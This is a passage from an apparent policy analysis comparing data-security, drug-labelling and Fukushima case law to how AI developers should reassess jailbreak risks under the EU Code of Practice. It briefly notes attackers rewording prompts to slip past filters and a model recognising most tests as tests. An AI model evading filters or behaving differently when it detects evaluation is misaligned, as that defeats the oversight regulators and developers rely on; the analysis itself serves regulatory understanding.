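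Because of the public information, Advanced couldn't easily argue that the flaw was minor, that nobody was exploiting it, that no repair existed or that it had needed more time. The ICO found that Advanced had known about Zerologon since 2020 and "ought to have been aware" of the official alerts. The second finding helps interpret the EU Code, under which the time for updating a Model Report runs from when the developer "becomes aware" of the grounds. Article 32 contains no such phrase, so the comparison isn't exact, but the finding shows that a regulator can expect a company to read prominent public warnings.

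Advanced may have patched the server. It had done some patching in response to Zerologon, but it kept no accurate record, and its repairs after the attack overwrote the evidence. The ICO counted the lack of proof against Advanced. An AI developer that tests a jailbreak, finds nothing wrong and keeps no record would be in a similar position.

The ICO also found that Advanced had been breaking the law since 25 May 2018, partly because it did not regularly scan its healthcare systems for flaws. That was the day the GDPR took effect, more than two years before the Zerologon patch. Failing to look for flaws was therefore a violation in itself.

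Advanced said it had held back multi-factor authentication partly because it thought customers would resist it, some of whom were part-time cleaners or contract workers without a suitable work device. The ICO recognised the practical difficulty but didn't accept it as a reason to leave sensitive health data without such a basic protection. AI developers face similar complaints about filters that block harmless questions. They have a somewhat better argument for holding back a safeguard, since an overcautious filter can stop legitimate research altogether, while a second login step usually takes the user a few seconds.

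The ICO set a fairly low bar for the "state of the art". Under that heading it cited an international security standard, Cyber Essentials and guidance several years old, and it described multi-factor authentication as "best practice". Ropes & Gray's *UK's ICO issues a 14 million fine for poor data security* describes the standards in the Capita case as "well-established state-of-the-art guidance". That phrase would be close to a contradiction under the EU Code, which ranks the state of the art above best practice. The British cases are a good precedent for acting against a developer that ignores a famous jailbreak, but are less useful against one that missed a paper published last month.

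### What the courts have allowed

Companies have argued that it is unfair to punish them under a standard that doesn't specify what they must do. The hotel group Wyndham did so after hackers broke into its systems three times and obtained the data of more than 619,000 customers. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected the argument, holding that a company has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful.

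The court required relatively little notice because the law is civil and regulates business. It accepted that weighing the costs and benefits of better security would produce some borderline cases, but a company isn't entitled to a rule that eliminates them. In 2007, the FTC had published a guide that advised businesses to check for alerts about new flaws and install patches. The guide didn't require any particular practice, but it and the FTC's published complaints against other companies could have helped Wyndham see that its security might be inadequate.

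Wyndham was a weak test of how far an open standard can extend. The FTC alleged that the company had used no firewalls at critical points, and the court thought the problem should have been "painfully clear" at least after the second attack. The court also assumed, without deciding, that Wyndham's conduct was unfair. A developer whose filters fail against an entirely new kind of jailbreak could still argue that it had no notice, but that argument would be hopeless by the third jailbreak of the same kind.

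Three years later another appeals court limited what the FTC can order a company to do. The case concerned LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory. A file-sharing program on its billing manager's computer exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. Tiversa, a security company, downloaded the file in 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services. After LabMD refused, Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file. The FTC eventually ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

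The court struck down the order because it was too vague to enforce. Judge Tjoflat's opinion in *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical. The FTC tells a judge that LabMD has violated the order by failing to adopt measure x. The FTC's expert testifies that every reasonable programme includes x, and LabMD's equally qualified expert disagrees. The order doesn't mention x, so the judge has no way to decide who is right. If the judge orders x anyway, the FTC can come back for y and then for z, until the court is running the company. Penalties could reach $41,484 for each day of violation, which made the vagueness more serious.

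Tjoflat assumed for the sake of argument that careless data security can be unfair, so the FTC can still judge past conduct by an open standard, but its orders have to be specific. In *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018), Debevoise wrote that most of the FTC's existing data-security orders were worded like the one against LabMD, and that future orders might have to address particular deficiencies. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog (2018) and a co-author thought the decision was narrow and "far from crippling".

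The Equifax settlement a year later suggests they were right. It requires the company to assess its risks and test its safeguards, and the board to certify compliance every year. It also includes a broad duty to maintain a comprehensive security programme, but because Equifax agreed to the settlement, no court had to rule on whether the duty was specific enough.

Under the reasoning in *LabMD*, an American court probably couldn't enforce an order telling an AI developer to "keep its risk assessments up to date with the state of the art", but it could enforce one to run a named jailbreak against a named model by 1 March and report how often it worked. Although the ruling doesn't bind the EU's AI Office, the Office would avoid a similar dispute by being equally specific when it requests measures from a developer.

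In case C-340/21 (2023), the EU Court of Justice ruled that a breach alone doesn't prove that an organisation's security measures were inadequate. The case arose after hackers published data from Bulgaria's tax agency. The court held that national courts must examine the actual measures, and that the organisation has the burden of proving they were appropriate. The ICO had taken much the same view of British Airways, finding that the attack had exposed the airline's failures but didn't by itself establish a violation.

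If courts approached the AI Act in this way, one successful jailbreak wouldn't show that a model's safeguards were inadequate, but the developer would need good records to show that they were adequate. The ruling's burden of proof may not carry over to the AI Act, because it rests on the GDPR's express requirement that organisations be able to demonstrate compliance.

### What exists for AI models

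Regulators of AI have only some of the tools that the ICO used against Advanced.

| What the regulator has to show | Software flaws | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Which flaw it was | A number in a public catalogue; Zerologon is CVE-2020-1472 | Collections of AI incidents and attack methods, but no catalogue of comparable standing that lists jailbreaks and the models they affect |
| How serious it was | A public CVSS score | The Frontier Model Forum's rating framework, which is preliminary and covers only cybersecurity |
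| Whether attackers were using it | Government alerts about the specific flaw | Government warnings about AI-assisted attacks, which seldom identify a model |
| Whether the company was affected | A scanner can check | The developer can run the prompts, if it has them |
| What the company should have done | Install the vendor's patch | Design and test a new safeguard |
| By when | 14 days under Cyber Essentials for serious flaws | No general deadline |

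Flaws in the ordinary software around a model can get catalogue numbers like any other software flaws, but there is a gap in cataloguing weaknesses in the model and its filters.

The missing deadline may be the easiest gap to fill. The AI Office could advise developers to test their models within 14 days against any published jailbreak above a certain severity rating. This wouldn't require amending the AI Act, because the advice would only help interpret the "reasonable amount of time" that the Code already allows, as Cyber Essentials helped interpret Article 32. The rating would have to be fixed on the day of publication, so that a slow developer couldn't benefit if it were later lowered.

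A deadline for repairs would work less well for jailbreaks, because they recur. Once a company correctly installs a complete patch for a software flaw, attackers can no longer use that flaw on the patched machine. A new filter against a jailbreak usually stops most attempts, but not all. Even if it blocks a technique 99 percent of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^100). The attacker can also reword the request until the filter no longer recognises it.

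A jailbreak can still work on a developer's next model, as FAR.AI found with DeepSeek. Software patches aren't always final either, and Microsoft released a further update for Zerologon in February 2021. But a developer that had to "fix" every serious jailbreak in 14 days would be tempted to block the exact prompts published and declare the problem solved. A more useful rule would require the developer to measure how often the technique works, including in reworded forms, and to decide whether its risk conclusion still holds.

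AI developers also differ from the companies in these cases, which had mostly failed to protect systems built with other people's software. The ICO fined Advanced for running an unpatched server but did not fine Microsoft, which had written the flawed code. A developer that runs its own model both builds the system and operates it. It has to develop a fix, which can take much longer than installing one, but it can then apply the fix for every customer at once, without relying on 400 employees to read an email as Equifax did. A business that downloads an open model and runs it on its own servers is more like Equifax, but it may have no patch to install.

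Data-security law has also been much better at punishing companies after a theft than at making them keep up beforehand. The ICO first contacted Advanced on 5 August 2022, after the media had reported disruption to the NHS, although the ICO found that the company had been in violation for four years. American law lets the FTC act when injury is merely likely, but likely injury can be hard to prove. An administrative judge dismissed the FTC's complaint against LabMD because the agency hadn't shown that the exposed file had caused or was likely to cause substantial injury, and the FTC's commissioners had to overrule him. The AI Office doesn't have to wait for harm, because it can ask a developer for its test records as soon as someone publishes a serious jailbreak.

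## Medicines: when new evidence obliges a company to change its warnings

Medicines regulators expect to learn of new harms once a product is on sale, because the tests before approval can't find everything. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has a 74 percent chance of finding no cases (0.9999^3000), while about 100 cases will occur among a million patients who take the drug after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration gives much the same reason for collecting reports of harm. It writes in *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations* that wider and longer use offers the first chance to detect rare and delayed effects.

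A drug's label therefore has to change as evidence accumulates. The label includes the leaflets for doctors and patients as well as the sticker on the bottle. It is both the company's public record of the risks and one of its main safeguards, so a company that strengthens a warning meets the duty to revise and much of the duty to act.

### Newly acquired information

The FDA approves the exact wording of a drug's label, and a company normally needs permission to change it. The main exception, in section 314.70 of the federal drug regulations, lets a company add or strengthen a warning immediately and apply for approval at the same time. The company must have "newly acquired information" about a risk, and the FDA can still reject the change.

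The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines "newly acquired information" in section 314.3 as data, analyses or other information "not previously submitted to the agency". It can come from new clinical studies, reports of adverse events (harm to patients that the drug may or may not have caused), or new analyses of data the FDA already has. The information must reveal risks that are different in type, more severe or more frequent than those in earlier submissions.

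Including new analyses matters because they can reveal a risk in old data. Suppose a company submits ten trials, each with six heart attacks among patients on the drug and three in an equally large group without it. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about half the time, so no single trial is alarming. Then a statistician pools the trials and finds 60 heart attacks against 30, a gap that chance would produce only about twice in a thousand times. The FDA already had the data on every patient, but the pooled result is new information. Similarly, an outsider might reread a developer's old test transcripts and discover that the model had recognised most of the tests as tests.

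A company may have to change its warnings before the evidence amounts to proof. When the FDA (2008) revised the rule, it required "sufficient evidence of a causal association". It tied that phrase to its existing labelling standard, under which a company must add a warning once there is reasonable evidence that a drug causes a serious hazard. The advocacy group Public Citizen had objected to the proposal, arguing that causation is a matter of degree, so companies shouldn't have to decide whether it is present before they warn anyone.

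Section 314.70 only permits a change, but lawsuits turn the permission into something close to a duty. Patients can sue under state law if a company failed to warn them of a risk. The company's usual defence is that federal law prohibited it from changing the label without the FDA's consent, so it couldn't obey both laws. That defence normally fails if the company had newly acquired information, because it could then have changed the label by itself.

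### Responsibility "at all times"

In April 2000 Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic with a migraine. A physician assistant injected Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth, directly into her vein. The drug got into an artery, where it causes gangrene, and doctors had to amputate her forearm. Giving the drug through a saline drip removes almost all of this risk. The label warned about arteries but had no specific warning about injecting the drug directly into a vein. A Vermont jury awarded Levine $7.4 million, which the court reduced because she had already settled with the clinic.

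In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against Wyeth, rejecting its defence that the FDA had approved the label. The Court held that a manufacturer "bears responsibility for the content of its label at all times". Levine had presented evidence of at least 20 earlier cases of gangrene and amputation. Wyeth had told the FDA about the first in 1967, but as more followed, it could have analysed them together, which would have given better evidence about the method of injection than any single case, and strengthened the warning.

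The trial court had found that neither Wyeth nor the FDA had given "more than passing attention" to the choice between injection and drip, so the jury had little expert judgement to overrule. This weakened Wyeth's best argument, which was that a lay jury shouldn't overrule an expert agency, because jurors see the woman who lost her arm and none of the patients who got quick relief.

Whether people can bring state-law claims over a product's warnings depends on what Congress has written for that product. In June 2026 the Supreme Court barred such claims over cancer warnings on the weedkiller Roundup, according to Law360's *Monsanto Wins High Court Fight Over Roundup Cancer Warnings*. Federal pesticide law expressly restricts what states may require on a label, but Congress has never passed such a restriction for prescription drugs.

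### When the regulator refuses a warning

A drug company can still escape liability by showing that the FDA would have rejected the warning. In *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019), the Supreme Court explained what the company has to show. Merck's drug Fosamax treats osteoporosis by slowing the breakdown of old bone. As early as 1990, Merck's scientists worried that this might stop tiny cracks from healing. The company mentioned the theoretical risk to the FDA, which in 1995 approved a label that didn't include it. Merck then began to receive reports of broken thigh bones. One doctor wrote that hospital staff had started to call the injury the "Fosamax Fracture".

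In 2008 Merck asked to add a warning about "stress fractures". The FDA accepted a brief mention of thigh fractures elsewhere on the label but rejected the warning, because stress fractures might not be clearly related to the breaks that doctors were reporting. It invited Merck to try again, but Merck withdrew the application. The label had no full warning until the FDA ordered one in 2011, and more than 500 patients sued.

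The Supreme Court held that a company in Merck's position must show that it "fully informed" the FDA of the reasons for the warning, and that the FDA told the company it would not approve that warning. A judge decides whether the company has shown this, because the question is mostly about what an official decision means.

The case then went back to the lower courts, which had to decide whether the FDA's 2008 letter meant that the agency thought the evidence too weak, or that it accepted the evidence but objected to the name "stress fractures". A federal appeals court found the letter ambiguous and ruled against Merck in September 2024. Winston & Strawn's *Supreme Court Has a Chance to Re-Clarify Albrecht Impossibility Preemption Test* explains that the judges felt bound to resolve a close case against the company. The Supreme Court declined to hear the dispute again in June 2025, which allowed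 1,046 claims to continue, as Mealey's reported in *U.S. Supreme Court Won’t Review Fosamax MDL Ruling On Preemption* (2025).

A regulator that clearly refuses a warning may still approve one later. In August 2025, Pfizer told a court that the FDA had rejected its request to add a brain tumour warning to the contraceptive Depo-Provera (Bolado, 2025, *Pfizer Says FDA Blocked Tumor Warnings For Depo-Provera*). That December, while Pfizer's defence was still pending, the FDA approved a tumour warning (Northern District of Florida, 2026, *PTO 30*).

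AI developers don't need anyone's permission to correct a Model Report, so they can't use Merck's defence. A developer might still argue that the AI Office had its report for a year and never objected, but that silence would count for very little under the reasoning in *Albrecht*. The argument would have weight only if the developer had sent the Office the troubling finding in full and the Office had answered that no update was necessary.

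### Published studies in court

*Hickey v. Hospira* (2024) is the closest match to outside research on AI, because the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, went through the published studies one at a time. The case concerned docetaxel, a chemotherapy drug that Sanofi sells as Taxotere. Hospira and Accord won approval for slightly different versions in 2011. All the labels warned of hair loss, but none mentioned that it could be permanent. Four women whose hair hadn't grown back sued Hospira and Accord.

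The trial judge was willing to count any later data showing that the warnings were inadequate. The appeals court insisted on the full definition, which requires new information to show something worse than what the FDA had already received. Hospira and Accord couldn't see Sanofi's confidential submissions, so the court used the published literature from before 2011 as its baseline. Nabholtz and colleagues had reported lasting hair loss in 4 of 54 patients (7.4 percent), and Sedlacek in 7 of 112 (6.3 percent).

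The court then compared this baseline with later publications by Palamaras, Miteva, Kluger, Tosti, Bertrand and their colleagues, and with the reports Hospira had received.

| Later evidence | What it reported | Newly acquired information? |
|---|---|---|
| Palamaras, 2011 | Seven cases among 8,430 hair-clinic patients, five of them after docetaxel | No |
| Miteva, 2011 | Six docetaxel patients, with no figure for how many people had taken the drug | No |
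| Kluger, 2012 | About 2 percent of patients | No |
| Tosti, 2013 | Five patients, and two more from a medical meeting | No |
| Bertrand, 2013 | 26 of 79 patients after five years, 21 of them with "minimal" hair loss | Undecided |
| Reports to Hospira, to 2016 | 43 cases, against about 161,000 patients treated | No |

The rate in Bertrand's conference abstract depends on whether "minimal" cases are counted, and the abstract didn't define the term. The rate is 33 percent with those cases and 6.3 percent without them, the same as Sedlacek's. The appeals court sent that question back to the trial judge.

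The women also argued that the studies together amounted to new evidence, as the amputations had for Wyeth. The court disagreed because the later studies found the same risk that the literature had already put at 6 or 7 percent. This is a faithful reading of the definition, but it is hard on patients. Researchers had described permanent hair loss since 2001 and the labels didn't mention it, yet the companies could defend themselves by showing that the risk was already known. They could have asked the FDA for permission to add a warning, but this defence depends only on what a company could have done by itself.

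The EU Code has a better baseline for this purpose. Measure 7.6 compares a finding with the developer's own justification, so a developer couldn't excuse leaving something out of its Model Report by showing that jailbreak papers had reported it years earlier.

Miteva's study carried no weight partly because nobody could calculate a rate from it. A researcher who publishes six dangerous answers from a model should say how many attempts it took to get them. Otherwise, the developer can reply that the result is consistent with what it had assumed. The comparison with Hospira's 43 reports is less convincing. Doctors and patients report only a fraction of side effects, so 43 reports among 161,000 patients, or 0.03 percent, isn't comparable with the results of a study that followed every patient.

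The timing of new evidence also matters. In a 2025 ruling on the vaccine Gardasil, patients lost because they couldn't identify newly acquired information and show when it had become available, according to the law firm Dechert.

### Europe's duty and the Roche reports

European law directly requires a company to keep a medicine's product information up to date with current scientific knowledge and to promptly tell regulators anything new that might change the balance of benefits and risks. Under official guidance, companies should search the main medical databases for possible side effects at least once a week, whereas the EU Code lets AI developers choose how they gather outside information. The European Medicines Agency also searches the literature itself for several hundred common ingredients, so that dozens of companies selling the same old drug don't all have to review the same article.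 The AI Office could search for new research on jailbreaks in the same way, at fairly low expense.

The case against Roche shows how regulators enforce a company's duty to look for side effects. During a routine British inspection in 2012, the company identified about 80,000 reports from a programme that helped American patients with insurance and drug supplies. Nobody had assessed whether they described side effects that Roche had to report in Europe. The European Medicines Agency (2012) announced that the reports included 15,161 deaths. Some of the reports dated back to 1997, according to Fox News' *Drug company Roche accused of not reporting possible drug side effects*. The programme recorded deaths from any cause, so many of these patients had probably died of the cancer or other disease they were being treated for. Inspectors also found problems with about 23,000 other suspected reactions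 and 600 reports from clinical trials.

The agency told Roche to assess every report and opened formal proceedings in October 2012 over 19 medicines. A year later it had finished reviewing the missing data and found no important new safety concerns, but the proceedings continued. Another 1.2 million records turned up at Genentech, a Roche company, and Roche challenged the repeat inspections in court and lost (European Biotechnology, *Roche does not have to pay US$685m fine*). The agency sent its findings to the European Commission in April 2014, the Commission returned the file for more work in July 2015, and the agency delivered a final report in July 2016. The Commission closed the case without a penalty on 15 December 2017, more than five years after the proceedings began. The agency's *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche* gives the full chronology.

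This was the first case under a regulation that allows fines of up to 5 percent of a company's EU turnover. Roche had accepted all the findings and repaired its system, and the Commission saw no remaining risk to patients. Van Bael & Bellis welcomed the outcome in *Roche Avoids Sanctions under EU Penalties Regulation* (2017) as a sign that the fines exist to improve compliance. This view has some merit, since a company that expects leniency has more reason to open its files to inspectors.

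But Roche couldn't have known the reports were harmless, because it hadn't assessed them. A regulator that closes such a case partly because nothing bad turned up is rewarding luck. If the AI Office did the same, a developer could leave researchers' emails unread for years and catch up only when somebody asked, though it would still face a long investigation.

More encouragingly, the inspectors found the problem while checking how Roche handled reports, and they didn't have to wait for a patient to be injured before they started. The AI Office could similarly ask a developer to list every outside finding it received in the past year, with the date and what staff decided about each.

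### Signals, periodic reports and orders

Individual reports seldom show that a drug caused harm, so regulators and companies look for patterns, which they call signals. One common method compares proportions. If 20 of 1,000 reports about a drug mention liver failure, the share is 2 percent. If 1,000 of 200,000 reports about all other drugs mention it, their share is 0.5 percent, and the ratio is 4. Under a popular rule of thumb, a ratio of at least 2, with at least three cases, is worth investigating. The method works even when nobody knows how many people take the drug. It can mislead, because news coverage can prompt a burst of reports and sick people have bad outcomes anyway, so a signal is grounds for an investigation but doesn't prove that the drug caused the harm.

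In Europe, companies also have to send regulators periodic safety reports that reassess a medicine's benefits and risks in light of all the evidence so far. These are usually due every six months for the first two years on the market, every year for the next two, and every three years after that. If the EU Code's exemption for unchanged models applied to medicines, most drug companies would never have to file a report, because a medicine doesn't change as evidence about it accumulates.

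Since 2007, the FDA has been able to order a label change if a company does nothing. McCrohan's *A Dynamic Future in Sight for Drug Labeling* describes this power as part of a wider effort to make labels a continually updated safety tool. The FDA first notifies the company of the new safety information, and the company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why the label needn't change. The option to explain would suit AI well. A regulator could send a developer a credible paper and get either an updated Model Report or a written reason for leaving it unchanged, without first having to prove the report wrong.

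Congress made sure that this power wouldn't relieve companies of their own responsibility. The docetaxel case suggests why. In March 2015, after patient advocates contacted the FDA, the agency asked Sanofi for its internal data. Sanofi produced 117 reports of permanent or very long-lasting hair loss, and its label mentioned the problem by December, within nine months of the FDA's request but 14 years after Nabholtz's study.

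### The cost of warning too much

A company that fears lawsuits has an incentive to warn of every possible risk. Doctors then stop reading the warnings, or patients refuse a drug that would have helped them. A woman who stops taking Fosamax for fear of a rare thigh fracture may break a hip without it.

The rules counter this in several ways. Warnings need reasonable evidence, which keeps out speculation, and the FDA can strike out a warning that a company has already added. Labels also have a hierarchy, from boxed warnings about death and serious injury down to lists of adverse reactions, so that minor risks don't bury major ones. The wording must also match the evidence. Most of the people who had reported hair loss to Sanofi were also taking other drugs that can cause it, so the FDA approved only the sentence "Cases of permanent alopecia have been reported", which leaves open whether docetaxel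 was the cause. The agency objected to "stress fractures" on the Fosamax label partly because the term understated the harm. Most doctors consider stress fractures minor, but these fractures needed surgery.

For an AI model, the harm from overreacting depends on which duty the developer is performing. An unnecessary update to a confidential Model Report alarms no one and mainly takes staff time, but an unnecessary filter can block a biologist's legitimate work, much as an exaggerated label can keep a patient from a useful drug. It therefore makes sense to require less evidence for a review or a correction than for a new restriction on users.

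### What carries over to AI

The principle in *Wyeth* applies easily to AI. A developer knows its model better than any regulator does, and it should remain responsible for its risk conclusion for as long as the model is on sale. The rule that a new analysis of old data can be new information also applies easily, and it matters even more for AI because test methods improve so quickly.

Causation is much harder. Medicine has an agreed way to find out whether a drug causes an injury. Researchers compare people who take it with similar people who don't. If 2 percent of those who take the drug and 1 percent of those who don't have heart attacks, and chance is an unlikely explanation, the drug has probably doubled the risk. Experts argue about particular studies, as they did over docetaxel, but they agree on what they are trying to measure, and a court can compare 6.3 percent with 7.4 percent.

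No such number exists for the harm an AI model adds. Researchers can give a model to half of a group of volunteers and compare how well the two halves do on a practice task, but the volunteers aren't criminals and the task isn't an attack. A person who chose to carry out a real attack might have managed it with another model or with none. Attackers also keep searching for whatever works, unlike patients, who don't try to make a drug harm them, so a rate measured in the past may not hold in the future.

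The worst harms from AI may also be too rare to count. Wyeth had 20 amputations to analyse, but nobody would want an AI developer to wait for a second biological attack before reassessing risk. A rule that required reassessment only after evidence of actual injuries would fail for these harms.

Part of the medical approach still works, because the first step from a jailbreak to an attack is easy to test. If a model answers 1 of 100 dangerous requests in plain wording and 60 of 100 with the jailbreak, the jailbreak clearly caused the increase. A regulator could reasonably demand that kind of evidence before requiring a full reassessment. But for now, the developer and the regulator have to use judgement to decide whether those 60 answers would help anyone build a weapon.

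## Fukushima: a disputed outside study and the decision to wait

Severe nuclear accidents, like the worst harms from AI, are too rare for anyone to estimate their risk by counting past cases. A nuclear plant's operator therefore has to decide how to respond to studies that predict a disaster it has never seen. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) faced such a study almost nine years before a tsunami wrecked its Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. Japanese judges have disagreed about whether the study obliged anyone to act.

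### From the 2002 assessment to 15.7 metres

Four of the plant's six reactors stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. TEPCO originally expected a tsunami of no more than 3.1 metres. In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for estimating tsunami heights, which relied heavily on past tsunamis. According to TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*, the company applied the method, estimated a height of 5.4 to 5.7 metres, and took precautions such as raising pumps.

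That July, a government panel of earthquake researchers reached a more worrying conclusion, which the Supreme Court of Japan's *2021 (Ju) 342* describes in detail. Three large "tsunami earthquakes", which produce big waves with relatively little shaking, had occurred along the Japan Trench since 1600, none of them off Fukushima. But the panel thought the trench had a similar structure along its whole length, so the next one could happen anywhere along it. It put the chance of one somewhere along the trench within 30 years at about 20 percent, which is roughly what three earthquakes in 400 years imply (1 − e^(−30 × 3/400) = 0.20). The chance for the stretch off Fukushima was lower.

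Disaster planners in the Cabinet Office had doubts from the start. The Tokyo High Court's later judgment records that they would have preferred the panel not to publish its forecast. They argued that nobody could guarantee that earthquakes would occur where none had occurred before, and that the government should be careful about spending heavily on that basis. The panel added a warning about its limited data, and in March 2003 it graded the reliability of its own forecast "C", or slightly low, for both location and probability. When the civil engineers' society polled experts in 2004, the seismologists gave an average weight of 0.6 to the panel's view and 0.4 to the view that no such earthquake would happen off Fukushima.

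The nuclear regulator asked TEPCO about the assessment in August 2002. TEPCO consulted one panel member, who had objected to the conclusion, and told the regulator that it would address the matter through probabilistic studies. The regulator accepted this.

In 2006, the regulator told operators to check existing plants against a new guide that covered even extremely rare tsunamis. TEPCO asked an affiliated company to work out what the panel's view implied. The affiliate simulated an 1896 earthquake as if it had happened off Fukushima, and varied the conditions. By April 2008, its worst case was a tsunami reaching 15.707 metres at the south-east edge of the site, more than five metres above the ground there.

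TEPCO's engineers presented this figure to Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear division, on 10 June 2008. Keeping the water out with a wall alone would have required one about 10 metres high, built on ground that was itself 10 metres high. The engineers told Muto that the panel had given no clear grounds for its view, but that it couldn't be ruled out scientifically and TEPCO would have to adopt it to get through the regulator's review. Two other operators were already preparing responses based on the assessment, while a third planned to consult experts about not relying on it.

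In July, TEPCO decided to build nothing for the time being and to ask the civil engineers' society to study the assessment. It would then carry out the works if the result called for them. The society was still studying the question on 7 March 2011, when TEPCO finally explained its calculation to the regulator. Four days later the tsunami covered the site in up to 5.5 metres of water and disabled the emergency power supply, most of which was on the ground floor or in the basement. Three reactors overheated and released large amounts of radioactive material.

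### Whether the study obliged anyone to act

TEPCO has to compensate victims whether or not it was at fault, so the main disputes about the study concerned the state and TEPCO's former executives.

| Ruling | Did the study oblige anyone to act? | Would acting have prevented the accident? |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court on the state, June 2022 | Not decided | Probably not |
| Justice Miura's dissent in that case | Yes, by about July 2003 | Probably |
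| Tokyo District Court on five former executives, July 2022 | Yes | Probably, but too late for one of them |
| Supreme Court on criminal charges, March 2025 | No | Not needed for the result |
| Tokyo High Court on the former executives, June 2025 | No | Not needed for the result |

The Tokyo District Court took the strictest view of the executives' duties. It found that the assessment had "a considerable scientific reliability" because leading researchers had compiled it, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). In the court's view, an operator had to prevent even an unlikely accident because one could threaten the whole country. The court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13.321 trillion yen, then about $94 billion according to Yamaguchi's *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis* (2022). The award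 included 7.0834 trillion yen for compensating victims, 4.6226 trillion for decontamination, and 1.615 trillion for dismantling the plant and treating contaminated water.

The court did not order a fifth executive to pay. It found that he had also failed in his duty, but only from about July 2010, when it was probably too late to prevent the accident. Who is liable can therefore depend on when a finding becomes strong enough to require action.

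The Tokyo High Court cancelled the award on 6 June 2025. The court weighed the scale of a possible accident against TEPCO's duty to supply electricity, using the knowledge and social norms of the time. It concluded that the assessment was not "pressing data" requiring immediate safety measures, as MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025) reported. The presiding judge nevertheless thought that TEPCO should have respected the assessment, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The suing shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

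The criminal case had ended three months earlier, on 5 March 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of two former executives, Muto and Ichiro Takekuro. Prosecutors had declined to bring charges, but a citizens' panel twice voted to force a trial of the two men and a third former executive over deaths and injuries that followed the accident, according to the anti-nuclear group CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*. The third executive had died in October 2024.

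The lawyers acting as prosecutors argued that TEPCO should have shut the plant down until it had adequate defences, not that it could have finished a seawall in time. The courts therefore asked whether the evidence was strong enough to require a shutdown, as the law professor 前田 (2025) explains in *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*. TEPCO's two Fukushima plants produced electricity equal to about 23 percent of demand in its area in 2008, and the company had a legal duty to supply power. The Supreme Court accepted that the assessment didn't show a "realistic possibility" of a tsunami higher than the site. It pointed to the low reliability grade and the lack of positive support for the panel's view, and noted that regulators and local governments hadn't fully adopted it.

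This reasoning is sensible for a shutdown, but weaker evidence might have been enough to require a smaller step. Justice Kusano, who agreed with the acquittals, added that prosecutors might have been able to charge the executives with failing to report the 2008 calculation promptly. Telling the regulator would have cost TEPCO far less than stopping its reactors, so the duty to report should have required less evidence.

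The criminal court and the High Court also had good reason to be wary of hindsight, because after an accident it is easy to pick out the study that came closest to predicting it and forget the experts who disagreed. But the grade of C is weaker evidence for waiting than it looks. It reflected a shortage of data about earthquakes off Fukushima, which doesn't show that they won't happen. The lack of official adoption is also an awkward reason for TEPCO to rely on, because the company had helped persuade the regulator not to pursue the assessment in 2002.

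### Whether action would have prevented the accident

The Supreme Court avoided the dispute about the study in its 2022 ruling. Evacuees argued that the economy minister, who oversaw the nuclear regulator, should have ordered TEPCO to protect the plant. Three of the four justices held that an order wouldn't have helped, because TEPCO would probably have built a seawall against the tsunami it had calculated. That tsunami would have flooded the site from the south-east, while the real one was much larger and also came from the east.

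Shinsuke Toyonaga, a lawyer who specialises in nuclear cases, told Stars and Stripes (2022) that the Supreme Court should have given a unified view on the assessment. Because it didn't, lower courts can reject claims against the state without deciding whether the danger was foreseeable. The Tokyo High Court did so in January 2024 (Japan's Ministry of Justice, *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件*, 2024). That ruling is one of eight that the Supreme Court made final on 22 January 2026 (Japan's education ministry, MEXT, *前回審査会（第69回）以降に判決のあった訴訟について*, 2026). In September 2026 an Osaka court again cleared the state, on the grounds that regulation would hardly have prevented the accident, but ordered TEPCO to compensate some of the 221 plaintiffs (张, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, 2026).

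Justice Miura, the lone dissenter in 2022, thought TEPCO would have had to make the important rooms watertight while it built a wall. A wall takes years to build, and until it was finished a single flood could disable all the emergency power at once. He thought watertight rooms would probably have protected the emergency power even from the larger tsunami that came in 2011. Its waves did little damage to the walls and columns of the main buildings, and the water got in through doors and other openings.

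Justice Kanno replied that no expert had seriously proposed such protection before the accident, and that the idea came from hindsight. TEPCO's documents weaken this reply. Slides for a February 2008 meeting that TEPCO's president attended listed better seals for doors and pipe openings among the options, and TEPCO's timeline includes "watertightening buildings" among the steps it took after February 2002. But these plans were for smaller waves, so they don't prove that TEPCO would have built doors strong enough for 5.5 metres of water.

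The burden of proof mattered as much as the engineering. The lower court had presumed that an order would have prevented the accident, because the state hadn't shown otherwise. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption, so the evacuees had to show what would have happened if TEPCO had built defences it never designed.

An AI developer sued after an attack could similarly argue that a reassessment would only have led to a filter too weak to stop the attacker. This would be a serious defence against a claim for damages. It would matter less to the EU's AI Office, because the Commission can fine a company for breaching the AI Act without proving that compliance would have prevented an attack.

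### Accepted rules and the latest science

The Japanese judges also disagreed about how new or widely accepted knowledge must be before the law takes account of it. Germany's Constitutional Court had dealt with that question in 1978, in a case about a fast breeder reactor planned at Kalkar. The owner of a nearby farm had challenged its licence. German law allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary in light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. A lower court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria.

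The Constitutional Court upheld the law. In the translation by Kommers (1997), in *Kalkar Case 1*, it distinguished three levels that a legislature can choose from:

| Level | What a regulator or court has to find out | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised technical rules | What most practitioners accept | The rules lag behind new technology |
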